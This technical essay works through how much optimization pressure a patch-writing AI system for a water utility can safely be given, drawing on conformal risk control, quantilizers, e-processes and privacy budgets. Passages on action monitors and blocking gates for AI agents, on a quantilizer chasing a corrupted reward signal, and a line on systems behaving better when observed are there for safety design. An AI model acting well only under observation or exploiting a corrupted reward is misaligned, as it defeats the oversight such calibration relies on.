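D = V × log2(V/ε) + (1 − V) × log2((1 − V)/(1 − ε)).

Here a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. These bits measure information about goals, so they aren't comparable with the bits of a selection budget.

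D grows with the number of bits it takes to identify a safe outcome. We divide by a because a given safe outcome may be impossible in the agent's actual environment, so the designer has to list roughly 1/a alternatives. With invented values of V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and a = one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suggest that specifying one outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome completely can take many more bits than finding a safe one, because many safe outcomes differ only in harmless details. The theorem would make an unlimited search impractical if ε or a were small enough, but Marklund and colleagues don't measure either value.

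The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one burst main is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within known groups of outcomes, but none between them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave other kinds of generalization to future work. Because language models generalize across many situations, the result is weak evidence about how much information real systems would need.

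Both theorems also assume that people's goals are independent of which outcomes are attainable, that designers fix the objective in advance, and that the agent finds the exact optimum in an environment it understands. Marklund and colleagues note that many deployed systems, which developers train for a limited time and then freeze, don't explicitly optimize such an objective.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information designers can provide, some combination of objective and KL penalty strength will let an agent do better on average than the best uninformed policy. The proof assumes that several uninformed policies are equally good before anything is known, and that some of them may turn out better than others in the actual environment. The result supports limited optimization in principle, but the improvement could be tiny,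 so it doesn't help a utility that needs 80% of its patches to work.

As an alternative to limiting capabilities, Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it works, by receiving feedback and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Their lower bound doesn't cover such an agent, and they leave open when this kind of learning would prevent a catastrophe.

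## Can the budget be calibrated from data without first estimating the harm rate?

The ceiling formula needs a value for h, and measuring a rate near one in a billion takes billions of tests. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) avoids estimating h. The user states a tolerated risk α for each decision, and the method calculates a cap directly from records of what a safe source did. This works well for failures common enough to appear in the records, but for very rare harms it needs almost as much data as measuring h.

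### Conformal risk control

The method builds on an older one from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Suppose the water utility ranks its pipes by predicted leak risk and inspects every pipe above some threshold. Lowering the threshold adds pipes to the list, so the share of leaks that inspectors miss can only fall. The utility has records from n districts and calculates the share missed in each, which is the loss. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

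(sum of the n losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. Adding B treats the next district as if it will turn out as badly as possible. If the next district is like the recorded ones, in the sense that every ordering of them is equally likely, its expected loss is at most α. The proof doesn't need to know how losses are distributed.

The method's guarantee requires the loss to move in one direction as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case where the loss doesn't do this and the guarantee fails. In a numerical version of that case, 10,000 settings each cause harm at random half the time, and the utility has ten records for each. At least one setting will almost certainly show no harm in its ten records. The calibration formula then gives (0 + 1)/11, or 9.1%, which meets a tolerance of 10%, although the setting's true risk is 50%.

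Prinster and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from the safest setting and stopping as soon as one fails. In the example, the first random setting they try would fail with probability 1,023 in 1,024, in which case they would keep the safe one.

### From a tolerance to a cap

Conformal policy control applies this search to the cap itself. It starts with a safe source, which for the utility is the checked base distribution, and an optimized system that may be unsafe. With one batch of records from the safe source, the steps are as follows:

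1. Record the loss that each of the safe source's outputs caused.
2. Calculate each output's ratio, which is its probability under the optimized system divided by its probability under the safe source.
3. Choose a small cap, β, and give each record a weight equal to its ratio or β, whichever is lower.
4. Add one unseen output with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss.
5. Calculate the weighted average loss. If it is at most α, try a larger β. Otherwise, stop and use the last β that passed.
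6. In deployment, draw outputs from the optimized system. Accept those with ratios up to β, and accept any other with probability β divided by its ratio.

Suppose engineers wrote 100 patches and had to roll one back. The utility will accept rollbacks for 10% of patches. The optimized system writes the same three kinds of patch as the engineers, but in different proportions.

| Kind of patch | Number among the engineers' 100 | Share under the optimized system | Ratio |
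|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Ambitious | 15 | 30% | 2 |
| Drastic | 5 | 50% | 10 |

The patch they rolled back was a drastic one. At β = 2, the routine patches have a total weight of 80 × 0.25 = 20, the ambitious ones 15 × 2 = 30 and the drastic ones 5 × 2 = 10. The unseen patch adds 2, for a total of 62. The rolled-back patch and the unseen patch count as failures, with a combined weight of 4, so the estimated risk is 4/62.

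| β | Weight of failures | Total weight | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 41 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 62 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 74 | 10.8% |

The search stops at 4, so the utility uses a β of 2. It accepts every routine or ambitious patch that the optimized system writes, but only one drastic patch in five. Overall, it accepts 60% of drafts, and 17% of the patches it installs are drastic, compared with 5% of the engineers' patches.

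Drastic patches are therefore 3.3 times as likely as under the engineers, although β is only 2, since rejecting some drafts makes the rest more common. To convert β into a selection budget, the utility has to divide it by the share of drafts it accepts. Here that gives 2/0.6 = 3.3, or 1.7 bits instead of the 1 bit that β alone would give.

If the engineers had rolled back a routine patch instead, even a β of 10 would have passed, at 9.3%, and the utility could have used the optimized system without a cap. The ceiling formula gives the same limit in both cases, because it assumes that all the harm lies in the outputs that selection favours. Conformal policy control can allow more selection when the recorded harm lies elsewhere. But in this example, changing one record moves the limit from a β of 2 to no cap, and the guarantee accounts for this sensitivity.

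### What the guarantee says

Prinster and colleagues prove that, for the next decision,

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here α is the tolerated risk and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if harm is scored as 0 or 1. The stability term, ε, is the average relative change in β from leaving a different record out of the calculation. If β typically changes from 2 to 2.2, ε is 10%.

The theorem assumes nothing about how harm varies between outputs, apart from the limit B. Proofs of this kind need something to change smoothly, and the cap provides this because changing β by 1% changes the probability of any output by at most about 1% in any environment. The theorem does assume that the safe source's own risk is at most α, so users must already have some reason to believe that.

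With α at 20% and ε at 5%, the bound on the risk is 24%, which may be acceptable. The utility's tolerance of 1% over 10,000 decisions corresponds to an α of one in a million. The bound is then almost exactly α + ε, so an ε of 0.1% would raise it to about one in 1,000, a thousand times what the utility tolerates. To keep the bound below two in a million, ε must be below about one in a million. A tenfold jump in β could then happen in at most about one in nine million swaps.

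Such stability is possible. If the utility had a billion harmless records, swapping one for another would barely move the cap. But swapping in a harmful record could halve the cap, so ε depends on how often harmful records occur, which is close to the rate the utility hoped to avoid estimating. Prinster and colleagues don't report ε for their experiments. They describe a correction for the related method without policies, and say an analogous one would work here. Users calculate how far one extra record could move the result, then aim for a stricter tolerance to compensate. With a tolerance of one in a million, this works only if the instability is already below one in a million.

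### How many records the method needs

Suppose none of the n records shows any harm. Write r for the true cap, which is β divided by the share of drafts accepted. An output's probability under the capped system, divided by its probability under the safe source, averages 1 over the safe source's outputs. The n records therefore have a total weight of about n, and the unseen output adds at most r. With B = 1, the cap passes if

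r / (n + r) ≤ α,

which for small α means that n must be at least about r/α.

| Tolerated risk per decision (α) | Records for no selection (r = 1) | Records for 3.3 bits (r = 10) | Records for 10 bits (r = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 10 million | 1 billion |

The utility would need a billion harmless records to use 10 bits. That is a third of the 3 billion that the 3/m rule requires, because conformal policy control limits the risk on average instead of with 95% confidence. If one record were harmful and had the full weight r, the utility would need 2 billion records.

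A better calculation can't remove this requirement without further assumptions. If one in a billion patches from the base is harmful and the system makes each harmful patch 1,000 times as likely, the risk is one in a million per decision. A billion records from that base would contain no harmful patches 37% of the time, and the utility then couldn't tell the base from a perfectly safe one.

The method is much more useful for lesser failures. If none of 100,000 past patches needed a rollback, their records would support a 1,000-fold cap at a 1% tolerance for rollbacks. Those records are too few for burst mains, so the utility would still need the ceiling formula for those.

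### Experiments with common failures

In their first experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested their extension of conformal risk control, which adjusts a threshold instead of capping a policy, on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,900 medical questions. GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared each claim with a reference answer. The method removed claims below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which can rise with the threshold. For example, if one of five claims is false and a higher threshold removes two true ones, the false share rises from 20% to 33%.

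For every target from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims over 25 random splits of the data stayed at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more. One of those methods must be more conservative because its guarantee is stronger, holding with high probability instead of on average. An old model labeled which claims were false, and its mistakes would carry over into the measured loss.

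The second experiment tested the cap itself on active learning, in which a system chooses the data it will learn from. The three datasets covered robot arm movements, noise from aircraft wings and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues marked some records as infeasible, mostly those with unusual combinations of features, which a system selecting for new information tends to choose. With α at 20%, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while prediction errors fell. In some cases the capped system had lower errors than the uncapped one.

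Each run began with 48 records and set aside a fifth of them, about ten, for calibration. By the formula above, ten clean records at a 20% tolerance allow a cap of about 2.5, or 1.3 bits. The experiment therefore began with very little selection, and it lasted only ten rounds.

The third experiment is closer to the utility's case because a language model wrote the outputs. The task imitated biological sequence design, using sequences of 32 symbols in which certain neighbouring pairs were forbidden. A small model with 14 million parameters, trained on a genetic algorithm's successful changes, served as the safe source. Prinster and colleagues then trained it further over 20 rounds to prefer high-scoring sequences. The share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without the cap, but with the cap they could control that share by changing α. At tolerances above 60%, the capped model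 did slightly better than the uncapped one.

They also compared the method with a standard optimizer on a two-dimensional problem with unknown constraints. At an α of 40%, the capped optimizer's violation rate stayed well below the tolerance at all three sampling temperatures tested. The standard optimizer had much higher violation rates, and its scores were similar or slightly lower.

These results are good evidence that the method can control common failures, but much weaker evidence that it can control catastrophic ones. Even the lowest tolerance in the medical experiment, 0.5%, is 5,000 times the utility's one in a million, and the 20% in active learning is 200,000 times that limit. The method probably wouldn't improve the utility's performance as it did in active learning, either. Avoiding infeasible sequences left more trials for good ones, but burst mains are too rare to affect average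 performance noticeably.

### Where the guarantee can mislead

The guarantee is an average over both jobs and sets of records. If 1% of the utility's jobs involve chlorine dosing, those jobs could carry 100 times the tolerated risk while the overall average stays within it. An unlucky set of records could also produce a cap that is far too loose, which the utility would then use for all 10,000 patches. Prinster and colleagues consider an average suitable for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but less informative about a particular action.

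The calculation in their experiments is also only approximate. After several rounds, the records come from several versions of the system, and computing the exact weights would require adding up every order in which the records could have appeared. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the past versions as one mixture. They also estimate the unseen output's weight from the largest value in a sample, which could miss a rare output with a larger value. With a single batch from the safe source, the utility can avoid this sampling problem by using r, which no weight can exceed.

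Calculating the ratios requires the probability that each source gives to an output. Language models provide this, but human engineers don't, so the utility would normally need a model that imitates its engineers, with the risks that imitation brings. It wouldn't need one for a quantilizer that occasionally installs an unselected patch, because those ratios depend only on q, how often the quantilizer skips the selection, and whether a patch scores in the top fraction. The utility could then use its engineers' own records, though it would still have to know which of their patches did harm.

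Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, also uses stability to prove guarantees for losses that can rise and fall. Prinster and colleagues say that neither result includes the other, because their own search is at least as cautious and generally needs a weaker kind of stability. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) offers further guarantees for finite samples. Nobody appears to have tested conformal policy control at tolerances near one in a million.

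Calibration data can also help people decide which jobs to hand over to a safe fallback, such as an engineer. A job goes to the fallback if switching would reduce the risk by more than a threshold set from the data. If the n records are independent and some further conditions hold, the expected risk exceeds the tolerance by an amount that shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n. With a million records, that is about 14 in a million before any constant factor, so this approach also needs a lot of data when harms are rare. If the fallback never causes harm, the expected risk does not exceed the tolerance.

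All these guarantees also require future jobs to resemble the recorded ones. If the utility calibrates its cap on patches from a wet year and a drought then changes its requests, the old records may no longer justify the cap. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and say users may then have to recalibrate or accept some extra risk.

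## When should the budget be tightened or loosened during deployment?

Every patch the water utility installs adds to its records, which might eventually justify a larger or smaller budget. But a clean record is weak evidence when harm is rare, and the utility will be tempted to read too much into it. Before it installs the first patch, the utility should therefore decide how the budget may change.

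### An adaptive rule

The utility could adopt a rule with four parts:

1. Start with the fewest bits that do the job, and never exceed the ceiling calculated from a cautious estimate of h.
2. Add one bit only if too few patches work, the evidence about each kind of harm has reached a threshold fixed in advance, and a named engineer approves.
3. Remove bits automatically if common failures, such as patches that engineers have to roll back, become too frequent.
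4. Stop selecting after any serious harm, or if the ceiling falls below the floor. Engineers then write the patches themselves until they have found the cause and estimated h again.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a similar asymmetry for AI agents. An agent moves up a level only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization, but it moves down automatically when quality drops. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent must not be able to approve the evidence for its own promotion.

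A burst main would call for cutting the budget by more than one bit. Suppose the engineers were 90% sure that h was one in a billion and thought there was a 10% chance that it was one in ten million. If one of the first 1,000 patches chosen with 10 bits bursts a main, they should become about 91% sure of the higher rate, assuming that selection raises the probability of harm as much as 10 bits allow in both cases. The ceiling for 10,000 decisions then falls to about 3.5 bits, far below the floor of 7.3.

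Removing bits also lowers the worst-case bound on harm but may not lower the actual harm. For example, a utility that widens its selection from the top 0.1% of patches to the top 0.2% will start installing harmful patches if they all rank between those two cutoffs.

Some loosening needs no new evidence, because the utility can divide the ten million draws that its tolerance allows unevenly between jobs. If it uses 9 bits for the first 5,000 patches, it can use 10.5 bits for the rest. (Privacy researchers enforce a similar running limit with a privacy filter.)

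### What a clean record proves

Suppose the utility has installed m patches with a quantilizer and none has done serious harm. By the 3/m rule, it can be 95% confident that the harm rate at its present budget is at most 3/m. One more bit halves the range that the quantilizer picks from, for example from the top 0.2% to the top 0.1%. Each patch that remains in the range becomes twice as likely, so the harm rate can at most double:

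harm per decision with one more bit ≤ 6/m.

Counting patches gives the same answer. About half of the m installed patches ranked in the top 0.1%, so they provide m/2 clean tests of the narrower range, and the bound is 3/(m/2), or 6/m. The bound also holds for best-of-n, because doubling n is the same as running best-of-n twice and keeping the better result.

The utility tolerates a harm probability of one in a million per decision, so it would need 6 million clean decisions to justify one more bit, 600 times as many as it will make in its whole deployment. Even if the present harm rate were one in two million, just low enough to justify the extra bit, the utility would burst three mains on average over those 6 million decisions and have only a 5% chance of a clean record.

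The formula is practical for less serious failures. If the utility tolerates rollbacks for 1% of patches, 600 patches without a rollback justify one more bit. Each further bit requires another 600 without a rollback at the new budget, so adding ten bits takes 6,000 patches. Justifying all ten bits from patches installed at the starting budget would take about 307,000. Going step by step takes fewer patches because each step tests the patches that the next step will favour.

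The factor of 2 applies only if the utility changes nothing but the number of bits. Even with the same budget, a new score might favour patches that the old one rarely selected, and the old record would contain almost no evidence about them.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, proposes giving a system more autonomy after it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. By the utility's formula, the harm rate with one more bit of optimization is at most 2% after 300 decisions without harm. That rate might be acceptable if the harm is a spoiled sample, but not if it is an explosion.

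### Adding prior confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference can also show how much longer a system with a clean record can run within an accepted risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start with the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. The result depends on the length of the next period relative to the clean record. They find that, for a 1% risk of any mishap in the next period, the assessor needs the following prior confidence.

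| Length of next period, relative to the clean record | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 53% |
| 20% | 86% |
| Same length | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 98% |

If the utility had been 86% sure that its source could never write a harmful patch, 5,000 clean patches would let it install 1,000 more with a 1% risk. Adding a bit of selection wouldn't change the 86%, because selection can't produce a patch that the source would never write. If the source could write a harmful patch, though, the extra bit could double the harm rate, so the utility could install only about 500 patches for the same risk.

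*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this reasoning to explain how regulators can certify aircraft. A new type may have made only about 1,000 test flights, while the whole fleet may make hundreds of millions over its lifetime. Regulators need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, and those flights provide evidence for the next six. But a growing fleet uses up the allowance faster. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a record that would justify a period five times its own length with a fixed fleet justifies one only about 1.45 times its length if the fleet grows steadily.

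The prior confidence is hard to justify for a model that writes software. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of no dangerous faults is plausible only for very simple systems, such as the safety monitor on a vehicle in a factory. For complex systems, they suggest confidence that the failure rate is below some small limit, but then the predicted risk can never fall below the level implied by that limit. A single mishap destroys all the confidence built up this way. They think this is reasonable early on, because a system safe enough to deploy should have no mishaps so soon.

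### Records from other deployments

If 600 utilities each installed 10,000 patches without harm, together they would have the 6 million clean decisions. They could add up their records if they all used the same source, check, score and budget on similar jobs, and if they included every utility that took part, including any that had accidents.

They would also have to assess each kind of job separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, because hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely change passwords and keys. Likewise, clean patches for tank-level displays shouldn't count towards an extra bit for pump controls. If engineers correct patches before installing them, the record measures the engineers and the system together and can't justify removing the engineers.

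Records from slightly different conditions can still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. In its example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

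Beyond some point, more evidence from elsewhere can increase the testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes this effect for cars that have driven a very long way in city A before moving to city B. The long record rules out most cases in which both cities have small but acceptable accident rates. In the worst case, much of the remaining probability is that A is extremely safe and B is not safe enough, which only more driving in B can rule out. A utility with an unusual pipe network should therefore be wary of relying on a huge record from ordinary networks.

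### Near misses

Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose relief valves stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous pressure surges from bursting a main. A rate of one burst per million decisions then corresponds to one surge per 1,000 decisions, and by the 6/m formula, 6,000 decisions without a surge would justify another bit. The utility could observe that many decisions during its deployment.

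But the utility would have to know what share of surges become bursts, and that share may be higher for selected patches than for ordinary ones. Bishop and colleagues call the link between such early indicators and actual safety a major concern. Some harms, such as those from confused units, also have no near misses. Near misses are therefore better evidence for tightening the budget than for loosening it. A rise in surges is a good reason to remove bits even if nobody knows exactly how many would burst a main.

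### Why repeated checks need a different test

The 3/m rule assumes that the utility runs one test of a length it chose in advance. If 0.5% of patches need a rollback, a run of 600 patches has about a 5% chance of having no rollbacks. If the utility keeps starting new runs until one has no rollbacks, it has more than a 50% chance of getting such a run within the first 14.

An e-process, a running measure of evidence against a claim, lets the utility check its data after every patch without this problem. It starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow if the claim is true. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies e-processes to language-model evaluation, gives the standard rule of rejecting the claim once the value reaches 1/α. The chance of ever rejecting a true claim is then at most α, however often the utility checks.

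For one more bit at a 1% tolerance, the claim to reject is that at least 0.5% of patches need a rollback at the present budget. The utility might compare this with a hoped-for rate of 0.1%. It multiplies the value by the ratio of the two probabilities of what happened:

- for a patch with no rollback: 0.999 / 0.995 = 1.00402
- for a patch with a rollback: 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.2

After 400 clean patches, the value is about 5. A rollback then drops it to about 1. Another 750 or so clean patches raise it to 20, which is 1/α for an α of 5%, and the utility may add a bit. Without the rollback, the value would have reached 20 after 747 patches in total. The 3/m rule is the special case in which the hoped-for rate is zero. It requires only 598 clean patches, but one rollback sets the value to zero permanently.

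Each extra bit adds another chance of error. If the utility plans ten one-bit steps and wants a total error of at most 5%, it can require the e-process to reach 200 for each step, which takes about 1,320 clean patches. It can run a second e-process, with a lower threshold, to detect when rollbacks have become too common. The threshold can be lower because a false alarm reduces performance somewhat but doesn't increase the worst-case risk.

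A confidence sequence gives a range for the harm rate instead of a yes or no. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains how to build one by running a separate e-process to test each possible rate and keeping the rates that haven't been rejected. For a 95% sequence, the chance that the true rate ever falls outside the range is at most 5%, so the utility can use the upper end at any time.

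### Rules that doctors use to raise doses

Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they first give a new drug to patients. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, which *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* defines as the highest dose at which no more than a set share of patients, such as 30%, have a dose-limiting side effect. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of papers from 2020 to 2022, found that 95.9% of trials started at the lowest dose.

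One common method, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), uses two boundaries fixed in advance. *A clinical phase I dose-finding design with adaptive shrinking boundaries* explains that doctors raise the dose by one level if the observed rate of side effects is at or below the lower boundary, reduce it by one level if the rate is above the upper boundary, and otherwise keep it the same. With boundaries of 24% and 36%, for example, they would raise the dose after two side effects in nine patients, keep it after three and reduce it after four.

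The utility could copy the fixed boundaries and single steps, but it must compare its tolerance with the upper bound on the burst rate rather than the observed rate. If one patch in 100,000 bursts a main, ten times the rate the utility tolerates, nearly every group of patches will cause no bursts, and a BOIN-style rule would keep adding bits. Dose trials can use the observed rate because they accept side effects in 20% or 30% of patients, so a few dozen patients provide useful information.

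The older 3+3 design, which 74% of trials in the review still used, doesn't allow doctors to raise a dose again after reducing it. The utility should avoid this restriction, because it would never recover the bits it lost to a false alarm about rollbacks.

### Conservative bandits

A company that tries out new web page designs may earn less while it learns which is best. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies how the company can experiment while keeping its total revenue at every moment above, say, 90% of what its usual page would have earned by then. Showing the usual page slowly builds up a reserve above the 90% line. The company tries another page only if a cautious estimate of the reserve would still be at least zero afterwards.

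The utility could use this rule to protect its success rate. Suppose its present budget produces working patches for 80% of jobs, and it wants to keep the running average at or above 72%. Each ordinary job adds 0.08 to the reserve. A trial of a new setting could fail completely, which would reduce the reserve by 0.72, so the utility needs to complete nine ordinary jobs before the first trial. Once it has evidence that the new setting usually works, later trials need a smaller reserve.

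Wu and colleagues prove that this does much better than building one large reserve before any experiments, and that it is close to the best possible. They tested it in simulations, whereas doctors have used dose-escalation rules on real patients. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also simulates a version that enforces the limit only at certain checkpoints, and that version's total falls below the limit between checkpoints.

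This approach doesn't suit burst mains, because no number of working patches makes up for one. Each serious harm permanently reduces how much more the utility can tolerate.

### Steering by harm instead of KL divergence

Some training programs for language models already adjust a limit on optimization automatically. After each batch, a controller measures the KL divergence from the original model, then strengthens the KL penalty if the divergence is above a fixed target and weakens it if below. This keeps training stable, but the controller doesn't measure harm, so it leaves the penalty unchanged if a model starts to produce harmful outputs while its divergence stays on target. If the model stays close to the original, the controller keeps weakening the penalty until the divergence reaches the target. A rule based on harm should treat its limit as a maximum and allow the model to stay below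 it.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the risk of harm to set the threshold an answer's score must pass before the system releases it. The monitor keeps an upper bound on the risk at each of several thresholds and uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the tolerance. Few monitors make such adjustments. *CENTRY* (2026) reviews several recent methods that track the risk of a running system and finds that none uses the result to adjust the system's components.

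*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* leaves open how a quantilizer could adapt its own threshold, and its experiments suggest why this is hard. An agent moved around a small grid in which one tile displayed the maximum reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. One, two or four other tiles were truly worth 0.9. The quantilizer chose at random among tiles whose displayed reward was above a threshold.

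| Good tiles | True reward, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The best threshold changed with the number of good tiles, but results varied so much between runs that only the differences in the first row are clear. In that row, the displayed reward rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as the true reward fell. An agent that adjusted its threshold to earn more displayed reward would have chosen the worst setting. An adaptive budget therefore needs evidence other than the score, such as incident reports.

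### Testing a change before making it

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) studies how much an organization can learn from its logs before it changes a deployed AI agent. In the experiments, a monitor scores each action the agent proposes, and a gate can block risky ones. If a new gate would end the task at the first risky action, the log already contains everything up to that point. But if the gate would refuse the action and let the agent try again, the log doesn't show what the agent would do next.

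They tested two gates of the second kind with a log of 7,200 tasks. They had decided beforehand to approve a gate only if they were confident that at most 25% of tasks would cause harm and at least 37% would succeed. From the log alone, they could only narrow the harm rate to 24–35% for one gate and 10–45% for the other, which was too imprecise to decide on either. They then reran only the tasks in which a gate would have blocked an action, starting from a saved copy of the system at the first block. This gave harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests, and led to the same decisions. It took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide on both gates.

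The utility can use a quantilizer's records to evaluate an extra bit of optimization because the patches in the narrower range are already among those recorded, just as it can use a log to evaluate a stricter gate. The records can't show what would happen in a wider range. To evaluate the narrower range, the utility must save each patch's rank as well as its outcome. Zhao and colleagues found that omitting one field from a log, the step at which harm occurred, raised the lowest harm limit they could certify for a gate from 6.4% to 15.9%.

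Their harm rates are far above what the utility would accept for burst mains, and they used a test environment and agents that weren't trying to evade control. The method would still suit the utility, at least for the harms its simulator covers. The utility could rerun past jobs with one more bit before installing anything.

### Late harm, changed systems and pressure to loosen

Harm that appears late can make a dangerous deployment look safe. If a patch can take a year to burst a main, the utility should count it as clean only after a year. A utility that installs all 10,000 patches within a year would then have no clean decisions to count until the deployment was over. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of BOIN for side effects that appear late, which don't always require waiting for every result. But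 for corrosion that takes a decade, deployment records will come too late, and the budget has to be based on the original estimate of h.

Changes to the system or its jobs can make old records irrelevant. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model behind an agent, the new model reproduced none of the 99 logged tasks exactly. A utility that replaces its source should return to the starting budget and estimate h again. Gradual changes are harder to notice, and an e-process that has reached 20 shows only that the rollback rate was below 0.5% at some time, not that it still is. The utility can reduce this problem by also calculating the rate over only recent patches and removing bits from the budget if that rate rises.

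People will also want to loosen the budget because better patches save money every day, while mains almost never burst. Bishop and colleagues describe intense pressure to authorize self-driving cars after huge investments. A clean record adds to this pressure even when it proves little. If one patch in 100,000 burst a main, the utility would still have about a 90% chance of installing 10,000 without an accident. Fixing the thresholds in advance makes it harder to treat such a record as proof of safety, but only if the managers who benefit from a larger budget can't change them.

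A system may also behave better when it is observed, in which case a clean record under observation is weak evidence for loosening its budget.

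## What does the setting of privacy budgets teach?

Statistical agencies and technology companies already set budgets of this kind to protect the people whose data they use. They can't list every way that someone might combine a published result with other information to expose a person, so they cap how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Computer scientists introduced this method, called differential privacy, in 2006, and Cohen later proposed it for copyright. Whoever uses it has to choose the size of the cap.

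### What the cap limits

Suppose a town's water utility wants to publish the number of homes that used no water last week. A burglar who already knew about every home but one could use the exact count to work out whether the last home was empty. To prevent this, the utility adds random noise to the count before publishing it.

A parameter, ε, measures the strength of the protection. Take any two databases that differ only in one person's record. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

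Pr(result in S from one database) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S from the other).

The standard way to achieve this is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014, *Differential Privacy*). The noise exceeds t with probability e^(−εt/c), where c is the most that one record can change the answer. One home changes the count by at most 1, so c is 1. With ε at 1, the noise exceeds three homes 5% of the time. With ε at 0.1, privacy is stronger, but the noise exceeds 30 homes just as often.

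Dividing ε by ln 2 converts it to bits, so an ε of 1 is 1.44 bits and the utility's 10-bit ceiling equals an ε of 6.9. The copyright guarantee near access-freeness uses the same kind of cap.

The proofs match too. Hsu and colleagues show that if a study would bring someone an expected cost of E without their data, joining raises it to at most e^ε × E. Like Taylor's bound, this one assumes that costs can't be negative. Both bounds hold regardless of what happens after the output appears. However the burglar analyses the count, the probability of harm can't grow by more than a factor of e^ε.

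Privacy researchers also add up the ε of every release, because an attacker can combine them, so ten counts at an ε of 0.1 each use a total of 1. The utility has to add up its bits only for harms that come from several patches together. Its 10 bits for each of 10,000 patches would make a total ε of about 69,000, which is far too large to protect privacy.

### Starting from an attacker's chance of success

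Hsu and colleagues found that researchers had tested private methods with values of ε from 0.01 to 7, often without explaining the choice. Lee and Clifton (2011), in *How Much Is Enough*, derive ε from the risk that an attacker identifies someone. In their example, a school has four students, one of whom has been on academic probation, and publishes a statistic about the other three. The attacker knows all four records but not which student is missing, so each student has a 25% chance of being the one on probation. The school wants to limit the attacker's confidence in any guess to at most one third.

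Before the school publishes anything, the odds on the right student are 1 to 3. The school tolerates odds of 1 to 2, which are 1.5 times as high. If the statistic can shift the odds by at most e^ε, the school needs

e^ε ≤ tolerated odds / starting odds,

so ε can be at most ln(1.5), or 0.41. The utility's ceiling has the same form, with a tolerance divided by a base rate.

Lee and Clifton's full formula also accounts for how the statistic behaves:

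ε ≤ (Δf / Δv) × ln((n − 1) × ρ / (1 − ρ)).

Here n is the number of people who might be missing, ρ is the tolerated probability, Δf is the most that one record can change the answer, and Δv is the largest gap between the answers the attacker considers possible. With the same data and tolerance, the limit is 0.38 for the students' average number of days absent and 1.62 for the median.

The starting odds depend on what the attacker knows. If Δf equals Δv, the formula allows an ε of 13 when any of a million people could be the missing one, but only 0.41 when the attacker can narrow the list to four. Differential privacy needs no assumption about attackers, but people who want to limit the absolute risk have to make one, just as the utility has to estimate h.

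### Starting from what people could lose

Hsu and colleagues calculate what an analyst would have to pay people to join a study. Someone whose expected cost rises from E to at most e^ε × E should accept (e^ε − 1) × E. With N participants and a budget of B dollars, the analyst needs

(e^ε − 1) × E × N ≤ B.

The study must also be accurate enough, which sets a minimum for N that depends on ε. As with the utility's floor and ceiling, there may be no value that meets both requirements.

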